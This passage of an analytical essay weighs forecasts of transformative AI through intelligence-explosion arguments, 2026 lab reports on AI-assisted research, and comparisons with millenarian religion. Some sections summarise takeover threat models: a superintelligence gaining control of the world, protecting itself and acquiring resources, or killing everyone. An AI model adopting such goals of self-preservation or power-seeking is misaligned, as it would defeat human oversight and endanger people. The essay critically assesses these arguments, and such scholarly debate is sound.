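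This helps to explain some odd alliances. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) notes that Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon all supported the October 2025 call for a prohibition. The ICCL rejects the premise that both frames share. It also wants regulation, but its reason is what it thinks AI companies are doing now, and it regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction that helps those companies.

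### What governments have paid for

A government that believed its own forecast would probably do some things that make sense only if the forecast is right. Most of the American plan fails this test, because new power stations, chip factories and quicker permits would help the economy even if AI were merely a useful product. The White House says the main obstacle is slow adoption by large organisations, which is a problem with technology that already exists. The export controls and the proposed data centres able to resist attacks by foreign states are better evidence that officials expect AI to matter a great deal in war, though they would also make sense for an ordinary military technology.

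The plan's provisions for workers are the hardest to reconcile with its promise of a new industrial revolution. It describes AI as complementing Americans' work, "not replacing it", but also proposes money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. The main measures are a research hub, pilot schemes and available discretionary funds. These would be reasonable preparations for a difficult decade in a few industries, which is a much smaller change than the plan promises.

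The EU planned to spend €20 billion on "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*. Capacity's *Inside Brussels' blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* reports that the centres were meant to support models "edging towards" AGI. But a government might also build them only to stop European companies renting computers from American ones, and later in 2025 the European Commission (2025) worried that just 13.5% of EU companies used AI. Shrishak and Birhane say that speculation about AGI is already costing taxpayers money, but their examples, a €7 million chatbot project for Commission staff and nearly €200 million in cloud contracts, are ordinary office expenses that would exist without such speculation.

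Hiring staff to look for dangerous abilities in new models is a more specific commitment. Britain set up a state institute for this in 2023, and more than 40 of the EU AI Office's 140-plus staff work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. These teams would have much less to do if AI stopped improving. But they cost very little compared with computing centres, so a government could sensibly pay for them while thinking AGI unlikely. China's targets for the use of AI fit ordinary industrial policy, since a country can put agents in its factories without expecting them to be smarter than people.

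The Sanders and Casar bill would come closer to meeting the test if it became law, because a ban on superintelligence is pointless if nobody can build it. But its supporters needn't think superintelligence is likely, since someone who put the chance at 5% might vote for the ban as a precaution.

Long-term budgets are more revealing because they reflect what officials expect of the rest of the economy. In the speech where von der Leyen said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, she also promised "a central place" in the budget running until 2034 for regional development funds and the Common Agricultural Policy, which has subsidised European farmers since 1962.

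## What philosophers argue

Governments that fear coming second in AI often assume that the winner could keep its lead. The best-known reason to think so is the intelligence explosion, which would soon turn a small lead into an enormous one. Philosophers have stated this idea as an argument with premises, so critics can say which premise they reject.

### From human level to superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) concluded that a machine that could design better machines than people can would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

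This leaves a gap, because a machine that can design a better one may not do so, and the improvements may be small. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

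1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers argues that superintelligence will arrive, but each of his premises and his conclusion hold only "absent defeaters". In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

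Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Some philosophers reply that an emulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

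The step to AI+ requires an "extendible" method, his term for one that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. A more accurate emulation of a brain wouldn't be cleverer either. Machine learning is more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies use machine learning to make today's AI.

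The last premise depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If an AI that is 10% better than its designer can build a successor 10% better than itself, and so on, the series will eventually pass any given level. Chalmers considers the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

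A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. People could also ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thought such failures of motivation were the most likely defeaters. But when he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government wouldn't stop the research, because a foreign power might then build the AI first.

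### From superintelligence to catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added an account of how fast the explosion might go:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of the next improvement

In one version of his model, effort rises with the AI's intelligence while difficulty falls. An AI twice as intelligent puts twice the effort into a problem half as hard, so it improves four times as fast. In this version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months (Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*).

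Bostrom thought that a project moving this quickly could gain control of the world before anyone else caught up. He also claimed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and acquire resources. A superintelligence could therefore be dangerous even if it had no hostility toward people.

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied this reasoning to present-day methods in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't reliably choose what goals the systems end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would pursue its own goals and kill everyone in the process. The claim in their title is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, so showing that the intelligence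 explosion would be slow doesn't refute it.

A slow intelligence explosion would still make catastrophe harder to argue for, Thorstad points out, because rival projects would have time to compete and people time to react. If the machines were also less powerful than Bostrom imagined, anyone predicting catastrophe would have to explain how they could destroy humanity. Thorstad doubts that hacking, money and access to weapons would be enough, since even all the world's nuclear weapons would probably fall short.

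### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Suppose researchers take twelve months to double the quality of their AI, which then does the research twice as fast. The next doubling would take six months if it needed the same amount of work. It will probably need more, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Whether the next doubling is faster than the first depends on *r*, the increase in research speed divided by the increase in work.

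| | Each doubling needs 1.5 times the work of the last | 2 times the work | 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third doubling | 6.75 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Tenth doubling | 27 days | 12 months | 38 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 3.8 years | 10 years | 113 years |

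When *r* is above one, progress keeps accelerating even though research gets harder. In theory, any number of doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would eventually stop this. When *r* is below one, progress keeps slowing and can level off completely. Chalmers considers a case in which the first generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on. No generation is ever more than about 21% better than the original.

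Thorstad thinks the evidence points towards slowing. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry did far more research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Bostrom had used the same history to support his model, assuming that research effort stayed roughly constant.

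In the example above, the explosion stops if each doubling takes 100% more research than the last. If chips doubled about 21 times in those years, each doubling took only about 15% more. Ideas can therefore become harder to find without preventing an explosion, provided that better AI speeds up research enough. If each doubling in quality made research only 10% faster, a 15% increase in work would make each doubling take longer than the last.

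Thorstad's case therefore depends more on his other objections. One is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. New chip factories, power stations and experiments all take time, and transistors are already approaching the size of atoms.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing have produced roughly linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But this argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. An extra 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent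 by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his own argument works on some measures of intelligence and fails on others.

Thorstad also places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, since fast growth usually ends. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Chalmers's main evidence that growth in AI would continue was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also odd to call Turing's advantage small.

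The best reply to him is that AI could make the number of researchers grow much faster, because people take decades to raise and educate, while a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a computer to run it on. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* describes an argument by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that growth can still accelerate if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. In June 2026 fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, made a related argument in "From AGI to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), they argued that growth in computing could produce superintelligence even if each system stayed at human level. A thousand copies, multiplied by ten every year, become 100 million after five years. But having more researchers wait for the same experiment doesn't make it finish sooner, so this reply does little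 to answer the point about bottlenecks.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies now have some evidence about AI speeding up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development.

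IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to them, and a separate Claude model graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI is "leading" when it does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

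The estimate relies on an AI's judgement of its own contribution, and it measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude finishes all of it instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest would raise this figure, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

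Google's evidence is harder to interpret. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. On 25 November, Schock (2026) reported in *Deepmind* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, thought the company was still some way from recursive self-improvement. But four days later Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

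He was probably using the phrase in two senses. AI already helps Google's researchers design, train and debug its successors, but it can't do the whole job without them. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he stopped short of claiming that the process runs by itself. The October finding was also about the whole research process, which can stay slow when some parts become fast. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the faster schedule doesn't show that the underlying research sped up as much.

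The setting may also have affected the emphasis. Google wrote the October report to assess dangers, and acceleration would have been a warning sign. Kavukcuoglu made the November remark to the Financial Times, whose readers include investors, and there acceleration sounded like an achievement.

These reports make it hard to deny that AI can contribute a great deal to AI research. They don't show whether *r* is above one. Finding that out would require comparing the time and effort behind successive improvements of similar size, and this may not become easier soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment published in November by the evaluation group METR, concluded that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

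### Is intelligence one quantity?

Calling a machine "twice as intelligent" assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Many researchers doubt this even for people, and the assumption is harder to defend for machines. In 2026, AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, yet another AI couldn't keep a shop out of debt.

Chalmers replies that the argument needs only one self-improving ability, such as programming, and some connection between that ability and others people care about, rather than general intelligence. If AI systems that program well can write systems that program even better, programming ability may grow explosively, and scientific ability may grow with it. The connection can also be indirect, since a system that is bad at running a shop might be able to design another system that is good at it.

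This answers the objection about the word "intelligence", but it narrows the conclusion. Anyone who predicts an explosion in a particular ability now has to show that the ability depends on programming. Chalmers calls this an open question and thinks the connection is more plausible for science than for happiness. An AI that improved without limit at writing software might still have to wait years to learn whether a drug was safe.

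### Could AI be a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) propose an alternative in which this kind of waiting is central. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects without becoming a rival species. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and spreading those products through society. Narayanan's example of an invention is language models, and his example of a product is an AI code editor. People then have to adopt the product and change how they work.

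Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI decades after it becomes technically possible, because regulations and working habits change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that test scores are a poor guide to economic effects, because a system that passes a professional exam may still be of little use in the profession.

AI companies can reply that their own research faces few of these delays. They can use a new model the day they finish training it, and no regulator has to approve the code it writes for them. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a few companies while hospitals were still buying older software. Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that most people's lives would change quickly, but a weaker reason to doubt the explosion itself. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the explosion on separate grounds, because they consider superintelligence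 "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

Their title is effective framing. Electricity helped to transform industry, and AI with a comparable effect could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, even though "normal" sounds like the opposite of "transformative". A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell expected the phrase to be misinterpreted, though constructively. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Critics make the same complaint about people who expect superintelligence.

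### How the conditions disappear

Someone can reject one premise of an argument and still accept the others. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring about the singularity sooner, and in 2001 described reaching it as fast as possible as the "Interim Meaning of Life". He later decided that a superintelligence would probably be lethal, but he could still believe that AI would improve itself. Someone persuaded by Thorstad can accept that machines may match human abilities but doubt that they will then quickly surpass them.

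A belief about transformative AI is harder to revise when it treats the outcome as inevitable. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think a transformation is inevitable from those who think it probable. Vernor Vinge belonged to the more confident group in 1983, when he wrote that the process leading to the singularity couldn't yet be predicted and was "not important". Showing that one route was blocked would not have changed his conclusion. Ray Kurzweil traced accelerating progress back to the Big Bang and called it the purpose of technological change. In 2009, by contrast, Bostrom made the outcome depend on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible.

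People who state their premises may still not give them up, and Chalmers allows centuries for his first premise to come true. But stating premises lets readers find an argument's weak points, provided that retellings keep the premises. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends Good's famous passage at "the last invention that man need ever make", omitting the condition that the machine be docile. Chalmers cuts the quotation at the same place. Gizmodo called the passage "a simple and elegant proof", although it describes only what would happen if somebody built the machine.

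A critic who had heard Chalmers present his own argument also misread it, in a commentary published by IEET, a technology ethics institute. The critic wrote that Chalmers claims there will "soon" be AI, but Chalmers's paper allows for it taking centuries. The critic also took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. Chalmers rejects this reading in the paper because it would reduce his argument to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

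The DeepMind paper of June 2026 was covered in two contrary ways. *DeepMind argues against the singularity* stressed that the researchers thought a sudden leap unlikely, but also quoted their warning that "Runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out." 新智元 announced that AGI was already out of date and that 100 million human-level AIs would amount to superintelligence. The researchers seem to have expected to be misrepresented, because they opened the paper by telling any AI asked to summarise it to give the definitions and not shorten the lists.

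## The comparison with millenarian religion

Many critics of the intelligence explosion object that it is an old story with a machine in the role of God, rather than disputing any particular premise. Scholars of religion have developed this objection in the most detail. They use "millenarian" to describe people who expect an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth.

### Cohn's five features

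The British historian Norman Cohn wrote the best-known study of millenarian movements, *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), about the prophets and rebels of medieval Europe. CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, lists five features of the salvation these movements expected, some of which the expectation of transformative AI shares.

| Feature | What Cohn meant | Does the AI expectation fit? |
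|---|---|---|
| Collective | The faithful enjoy it as a group | Partly. Everyone would share the benefits or the disaster, whether or not they believed in it |
| Earthly | It happens on this earth, not in heaven | Yes, apart from hopes of living on as software |
| Imminent | It comes soon and suddenly | For some. Kokotajlo expects this, but Chalmers allowed centuries and Karpathy expects no sharp break |
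| Total | Life becomes perfect, not merely better | For a few. Kurzweil comes close, while Amodei doubts that AI will favour democracy |
| Miraculous | Supernatural powers bring it about | No. Engineers would bring it about with chips and electricity |

Forecasts of extinction fit Cohn's definition worst, because he was defining a kind of salvation. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the machines kill believers and sceptics alike, and nothing better follows. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, makes the same distinction in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He points out that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction leaves nobody to care about right and wrong.

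The lack of a miracle is a weaker objection to the comparison than it may seem. Cohn saw the medieval pattern in Nazism and Soviet communism, neither of which relied on God. Later scholars have broadened the category further. According to CDAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), Catherine Wessinger's influential definition allows salvation to be heavenly and covers secular cases, such as groups that expect help from aliens. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* applies the term to any belief that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race.

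By this last definition, most people who expect transformative AI are millenarians. The definition also covers anyone who forecasts it correctly, so the label doesn't show whether a forecast is reasonable. The label also has associations that don't fit most AI forecasts. Cohn was most interested in the urge to purify the world by killing the people who supposedly corrupt it, and forecasts of AI rarely include a human enemy of that kind.

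### How scholars make the case

David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineering has had religious motives for about a thousand years. Medieval monks came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in Eden. Noble emphasizes Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and believed the last was about to begin. He then traces these hopes through nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen treat current excitement about AI as the latest episode in the history Noble describes, and compare it to a tent revival.

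Noble's examples suggest that a religious motive doesn't make a technology fail. Nuclear weapons, spaceflight and genetic engineering all work, whatever their inventors hoped to find in them. His history helps explain why people devote their lives to a technology, but it gives little reason to expect that AI will disappoint.

Parallels with Joachim are also easy to find. Ray Kurzweil divides history into six epochs, starting with the physics of the early universe and ending when intelligence fills the cosmos. A reader who wants these to match Joachim's three ages can group them, in order, in ten different ways.

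The religion scholar Robert Geraci made a closer comparison in "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article that he expanded into a book in 2010. He compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with the work of Kurzweil and other writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the engineer Kevin Warwick, who experimented with implants in his own body, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines. In the ancient texts, the present world is corrupt, God will replace it with a perfect one, and the righteous will receive new bodies to live in it. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's writing, biological life is weak and ignorant, evolution takes the place of God, machines will bring a better world, and people will copy their minds into computers to join it.

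Geraci's description fits the writers he chose well, but they are unusually interested in leaving the body behind. Amodei, by contrast, puts mind uploading outside the period he writes about. Someone who expects AI to automate office work by 2030 needn't want a new body or think the old world is corrupt.

A newer book, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, covers the current generation. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, likens the people in it to the alchemists who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to spend his realm's money on the Philosopher's Stone. Both groups promised wealth and endless youth, and rulers listened to both. Farrell recommends the book as a guide to AI as a myth, and says that it has little about AI as a working technology. That focus is sensible, but the comparison with alchemy depends on whether the technology works, since Rudolf's money was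 wasted because the alchemists' methods didn't.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres examine where beliefs about transformative AI came from rather than the story they tell. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) takes its name from seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven overlap in members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build AGI. In their account, people who hope for a machine utopia and people who fear extinction belong to the same movement. They recommend giving up on a machine meant to do everything and building systems with a limited purpose, which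 engineers can test properly.

Grouping these movements together makes some sense as history. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later shaped both longtermism and the study of AI risk. The grouping works less well as an account of what people in AI believe now. Effective altruists who want to slow AI down disagree with enthusiasts who want to speed it up about the most important practical question, and a programmer may join OpenAI for the salary without having heard of cosmism. Descent from eugenics doesn't show that the ideas are wrong, since several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists and their methods still work. The advice about testing is stronger than the historical argument and doesn't depend on it.

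In *How AGI Became the Most Consequential Conspiracy Theory of Our Time* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven instead compared belief in AGI to belief in conspiracy theories. He argued that both persist for many of the same reasons, including that the ideas are flexible enough to survive failed predictions and that believers can feel they have seen a truth others miss.

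However, conspiracy theories usually involve secret plots, and AI companies announce their intentions publicly. Heaven's point about flexibility is stronger, but it applies only to speakers who leave "AGI" undefined. The evidence for AGI has also grown stronger, which seldom happens with conspiracy theories. About a year after the article, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

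### What researchers found in the field

Texts by famous authors can't show how ordinary believers hold their beliefs or whether there are many such believers, but a few researchers have investigated these questions.

In 2016 the anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. About 60 people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy or a technical subject. One speaker told them they had a duty to phase out suffering, and that writing journal articles wasn't enough. The society behind the conference was looking for a single rule to guide all ethical decisions. When Singler suggested that this sounded like religious talk about a deity, the society's members strongly denied it. Their denial is weak evidence against her suggestion, because on Van Leeuwen's theory people with a religious credence would sincerely call it something else.

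A smaller incident during the conference is more informative. The AI AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and one speaker was pleased because he had won a bet with another academic about when this would happen. He had committed to a date and stood to lose something if he was wrong, which is how people treat a factual belief.

Singler also followed LessWrong, the online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, without taking part. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views. Yet the example critics cite most often comes from this forum. In 2010 a member called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that would punish everyone who had known it might exist but hadn't helped build it. Readers named it Roko's Basilisk, after a monster that kills people who look at it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had done some readers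 "actual psychological damage". Singler compares the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that the risk of hell makes it prudent to believe in God, and some members noticed the similarity at the time.

Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls the basilisk the largest and most influential belief community of its kind. He gives no number of believers, and its most prominent supposed prophet deleted the post and told everyone to stop talking about it, which is odd for a creed. Some readers took the idea seriously enough to lose sleep, but a frightening argument can upset people who think it is probably wrong. Nobody has established how many readers lost sleep, or how many of them changed their behaviour.

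Singler's later work is about a much wider public. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected 181 tweets containing that phrase, posted between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. Some people felt blessed because a video they had made was popular, others because Spotify had picked good songs for them. The most widely shared tweet came from a Twitter executive who had overheard a Lyft driver use the phrase about a good day's work. Singler says the expression isn't common. She is interested in how easily a joke or a metaphor can turn into a claim about how the world works, especially among people whose income depends on software they can't inspect. But the drivers and video-makers were talking about ranking and dispatch software, so their tweets provide very little evidence about belief in AGI.

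For *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) collected 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums, including ones on the singularity and on Christianity. They used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual points and group them into 29 themes, such as AI as saviour or as Antichrist. They conclude that new belief systems are forming around AI, and say the religious framing arose "organically" because users had chosen religious words themselves.

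Cheres and colleagues found their texts by searching for phrases like "AI god", "worship AI" and "Church of AI", so the collection was bound to be full of religious words. They also searched for "I talk to ChatGPT every day" and filed the results under prayer and ritual, although talking to something every day isn't in itself religious. Some of the posts are obviously jokes, including one from a user who stays polite to the AI so that it will spare him when the revolution comes. The collection shows what religious talk about AI sounds like, but it can't show that such talk is common or growing.

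Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied a group nearer to the technology, the AI safety community. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) examines how this community forms and spreads its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues call it an "epistemic community", a network whose members share standards for what counts as knowledge. They found that the community's moral convictions and factual claims reinforce each other, and that members carry both into companies, universities and government.

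This is a reason to worry about groupthink, whether or not the community resembles a religion. Most academic fields also have forums, careers and prizes. A creed would differ in how it treats dissent, and here the prizes count in the community's favour. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. Churches rarely reward arguments against their own doctrines. However, the funder chose the winners, so the contest is only modest evidence of an open mind.

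Of the people in these studies, the 25 British AI specialists interviewed between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) least resemble religious believers. They didn't agree on what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it. They complained that hype made people expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. In the terms used for the five tests, they were knowingly making strategic statements when they exaggerated.

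Galanos blames the talk of utopia and doom mainly on public figures who weren't AI specialists, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. This was a fair description of the debate in 2017, but it is now out of date. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have since joined in the warnings, and the people making the grandest promises now run the leading laboratories. Nobody has published comparable interviews with a representative sample of those laboratories' staff, the people the religious comparison is usually about.

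### Worshippers and forecasters

A few people worship AI, or have tried to. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. He told the American tax authorities that it would promote the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2017 he told Wired that a machine a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god, though not in the sense of causing hurricanes. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he said he was restarting it and that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Epstein reports the figure from a television interview, and there is no sign that anyone has checked it.

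Levandowski claimed that a machine of enormous intelligence is coming and that people should worship it. The first claim is a forecast, but the second is a judgement that no amount of progress in AI could prove right or wrong. Yudkowsky accepts something close to the forecast but concludes that nobody should build the machine. Conversely, a person who prays to ChatGPT may have no opinion about when AGI will arrive.

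Researchers sometimes treat these groups as one. AI and Faith's *"New" New Religious Movements* describes a forthcoming book by Calvin Mercer and Tracy Trothen that uses methods developed for studying new religions to assess transhumanism alongside religious groups that embrace advanced AI. Those methods suit Way of the Future, which had a founder and a doctrine and sought tax-exempt status, but they are much less suited to a forecaster on Metaculus. If he changes his predicted date for transformative AI when a new model disappoints him, and feels no reverence for AI, calling him a religious believer adds no information about him.

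Some enthusiasts for accelerating AI fall in between. They say they would welcome a superintelligence that replaced humanity, which is a moral attitude to the machine as well as a prediction about it. Moynihan suspects they say this partly to gain notoriety. Van Leeuwen's theory would suggest watching how they behave away from their audience.

### Do old failures predict a new one?

Resembling religion does not make a forecast wrong, any more than an idea's origin does. The track record of such forecasts is a more serious problem. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them within Judaism, Christianity or Islam. A writer in The New York Review of Books, discussing Cohn's work, described the record of millenarian promises as "100 percent failure". Thelot also sets out six stages that these stories share, from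 a corrupt present through prophecy and tribulation to a final utopia, and finds all six in the story of AI. Thelot concludes that the warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

Thelot doesn't turn this record into a probability, but it is easy to do. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as:

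(past successes + 1) ÷ (past attempts + 2)

With no successes in 200 predictions, the estimate is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. It is fair to ask anyone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of ending the world why this prediction is so much better than its predecessors. But even 0.5% doesn't support the conclusion about policy. A 0.5% chance of killing everyone on earth amounts to about 40 million expected deaths, and governments spend large sums to prevent much smaller disasters.

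No record of past predictions could include a prediction of total extinction that came true, because nobody would be alive to update it. This doesn't excuse the many prophets who promised a new age that people would live to see.

The 0.5% figure also depends on grouping AI forecasts with the other entries on the list. Most of those rest on scripture or revelation, so including AI forecasts already assumes that the religious comparison is sound. One could instead compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, although this selects for transformations that happened. Comparing it with technologies whose promoters promised wonders would give a mixture of successes, such as computer chips, and disappointments, such as pig organs for transplant. All three choices are defensible but give very different answers, and people tend to choose after deciding which answer they want.

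A base rate is only a starting point. Suppose someone accepts the 0.5%, which is odds of 1 to 201, and then considers the evidence specific to AI, including what present systems can do. If that evidence is 20 times as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 201, or a probability of about 9%. The followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return in 1844, relied on calculations from the Book of Daniel. An outsider had no reason to think those calculations were more likely to exist if Miller was right. Most of the disagreement about AI is about whether the multiplier is nearer to 1 or to 1,000, and a list of failed prophecies does not help to estimate it.

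Warnings about real dangers also fit the template. Thelot gives scientists diverting an approaching asteroid at the last moment as a secular version of divine intervention. Asteroids do hit the earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it, to practise diverting them. Warnings of nuclear war include a sinful present, an imminent catastrophe and a call to repent, and the weapons are real. Climate scientists describe a coming tribulation and ask people to change how they live, and Moynihan notes that their opponents call them fanatics for it.

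A warning's resemblance to millenarian religion is evidence against it only if false warnings have that resemblance more often than true ones. They probably do, because someone inventing a danger will tend to borrow a familiar plot, while a real danger need not follow one. But nobody has measured the difference, and the nuclear and climate examples suggest that it isn't enormous.

The last reply is that the people forecasting transformative AI are also building it. The Millerites could only wait, whereas the head of an AI company can hire engineers and buy chips. This is a good reply, but it is less decisive than it sounds, because some of Cohn's prophets also set to work. In the 1530s John of Leiden ruled a messianic kingdom in the German city of Münster, but this led to a siege rather than the transformation of the world. AI companies similarly control whether they build a more capable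 machine, and they can show their progress along the way. They have much less control over whether it ends disease and poverty or wipes out humanity. Their ability to build is therefore a reason to take forecasts of powerful AI more seriously than forecasts that it will bring paradise.

### Dropping the comparison, or taking it literally

Moynihan wants to separate religion from the debate about AI, though he finds more parallels between them than most critics do. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham worried about a God who could do anything, and distinguished what God could do from the orderly way he had chosen to act. Moynihan sees a similar distinction between an unaligned superintelligence and an aligned one, whose goals fit human interests. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human existence, so he has a professional reason to want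 people to take those threats seriously.

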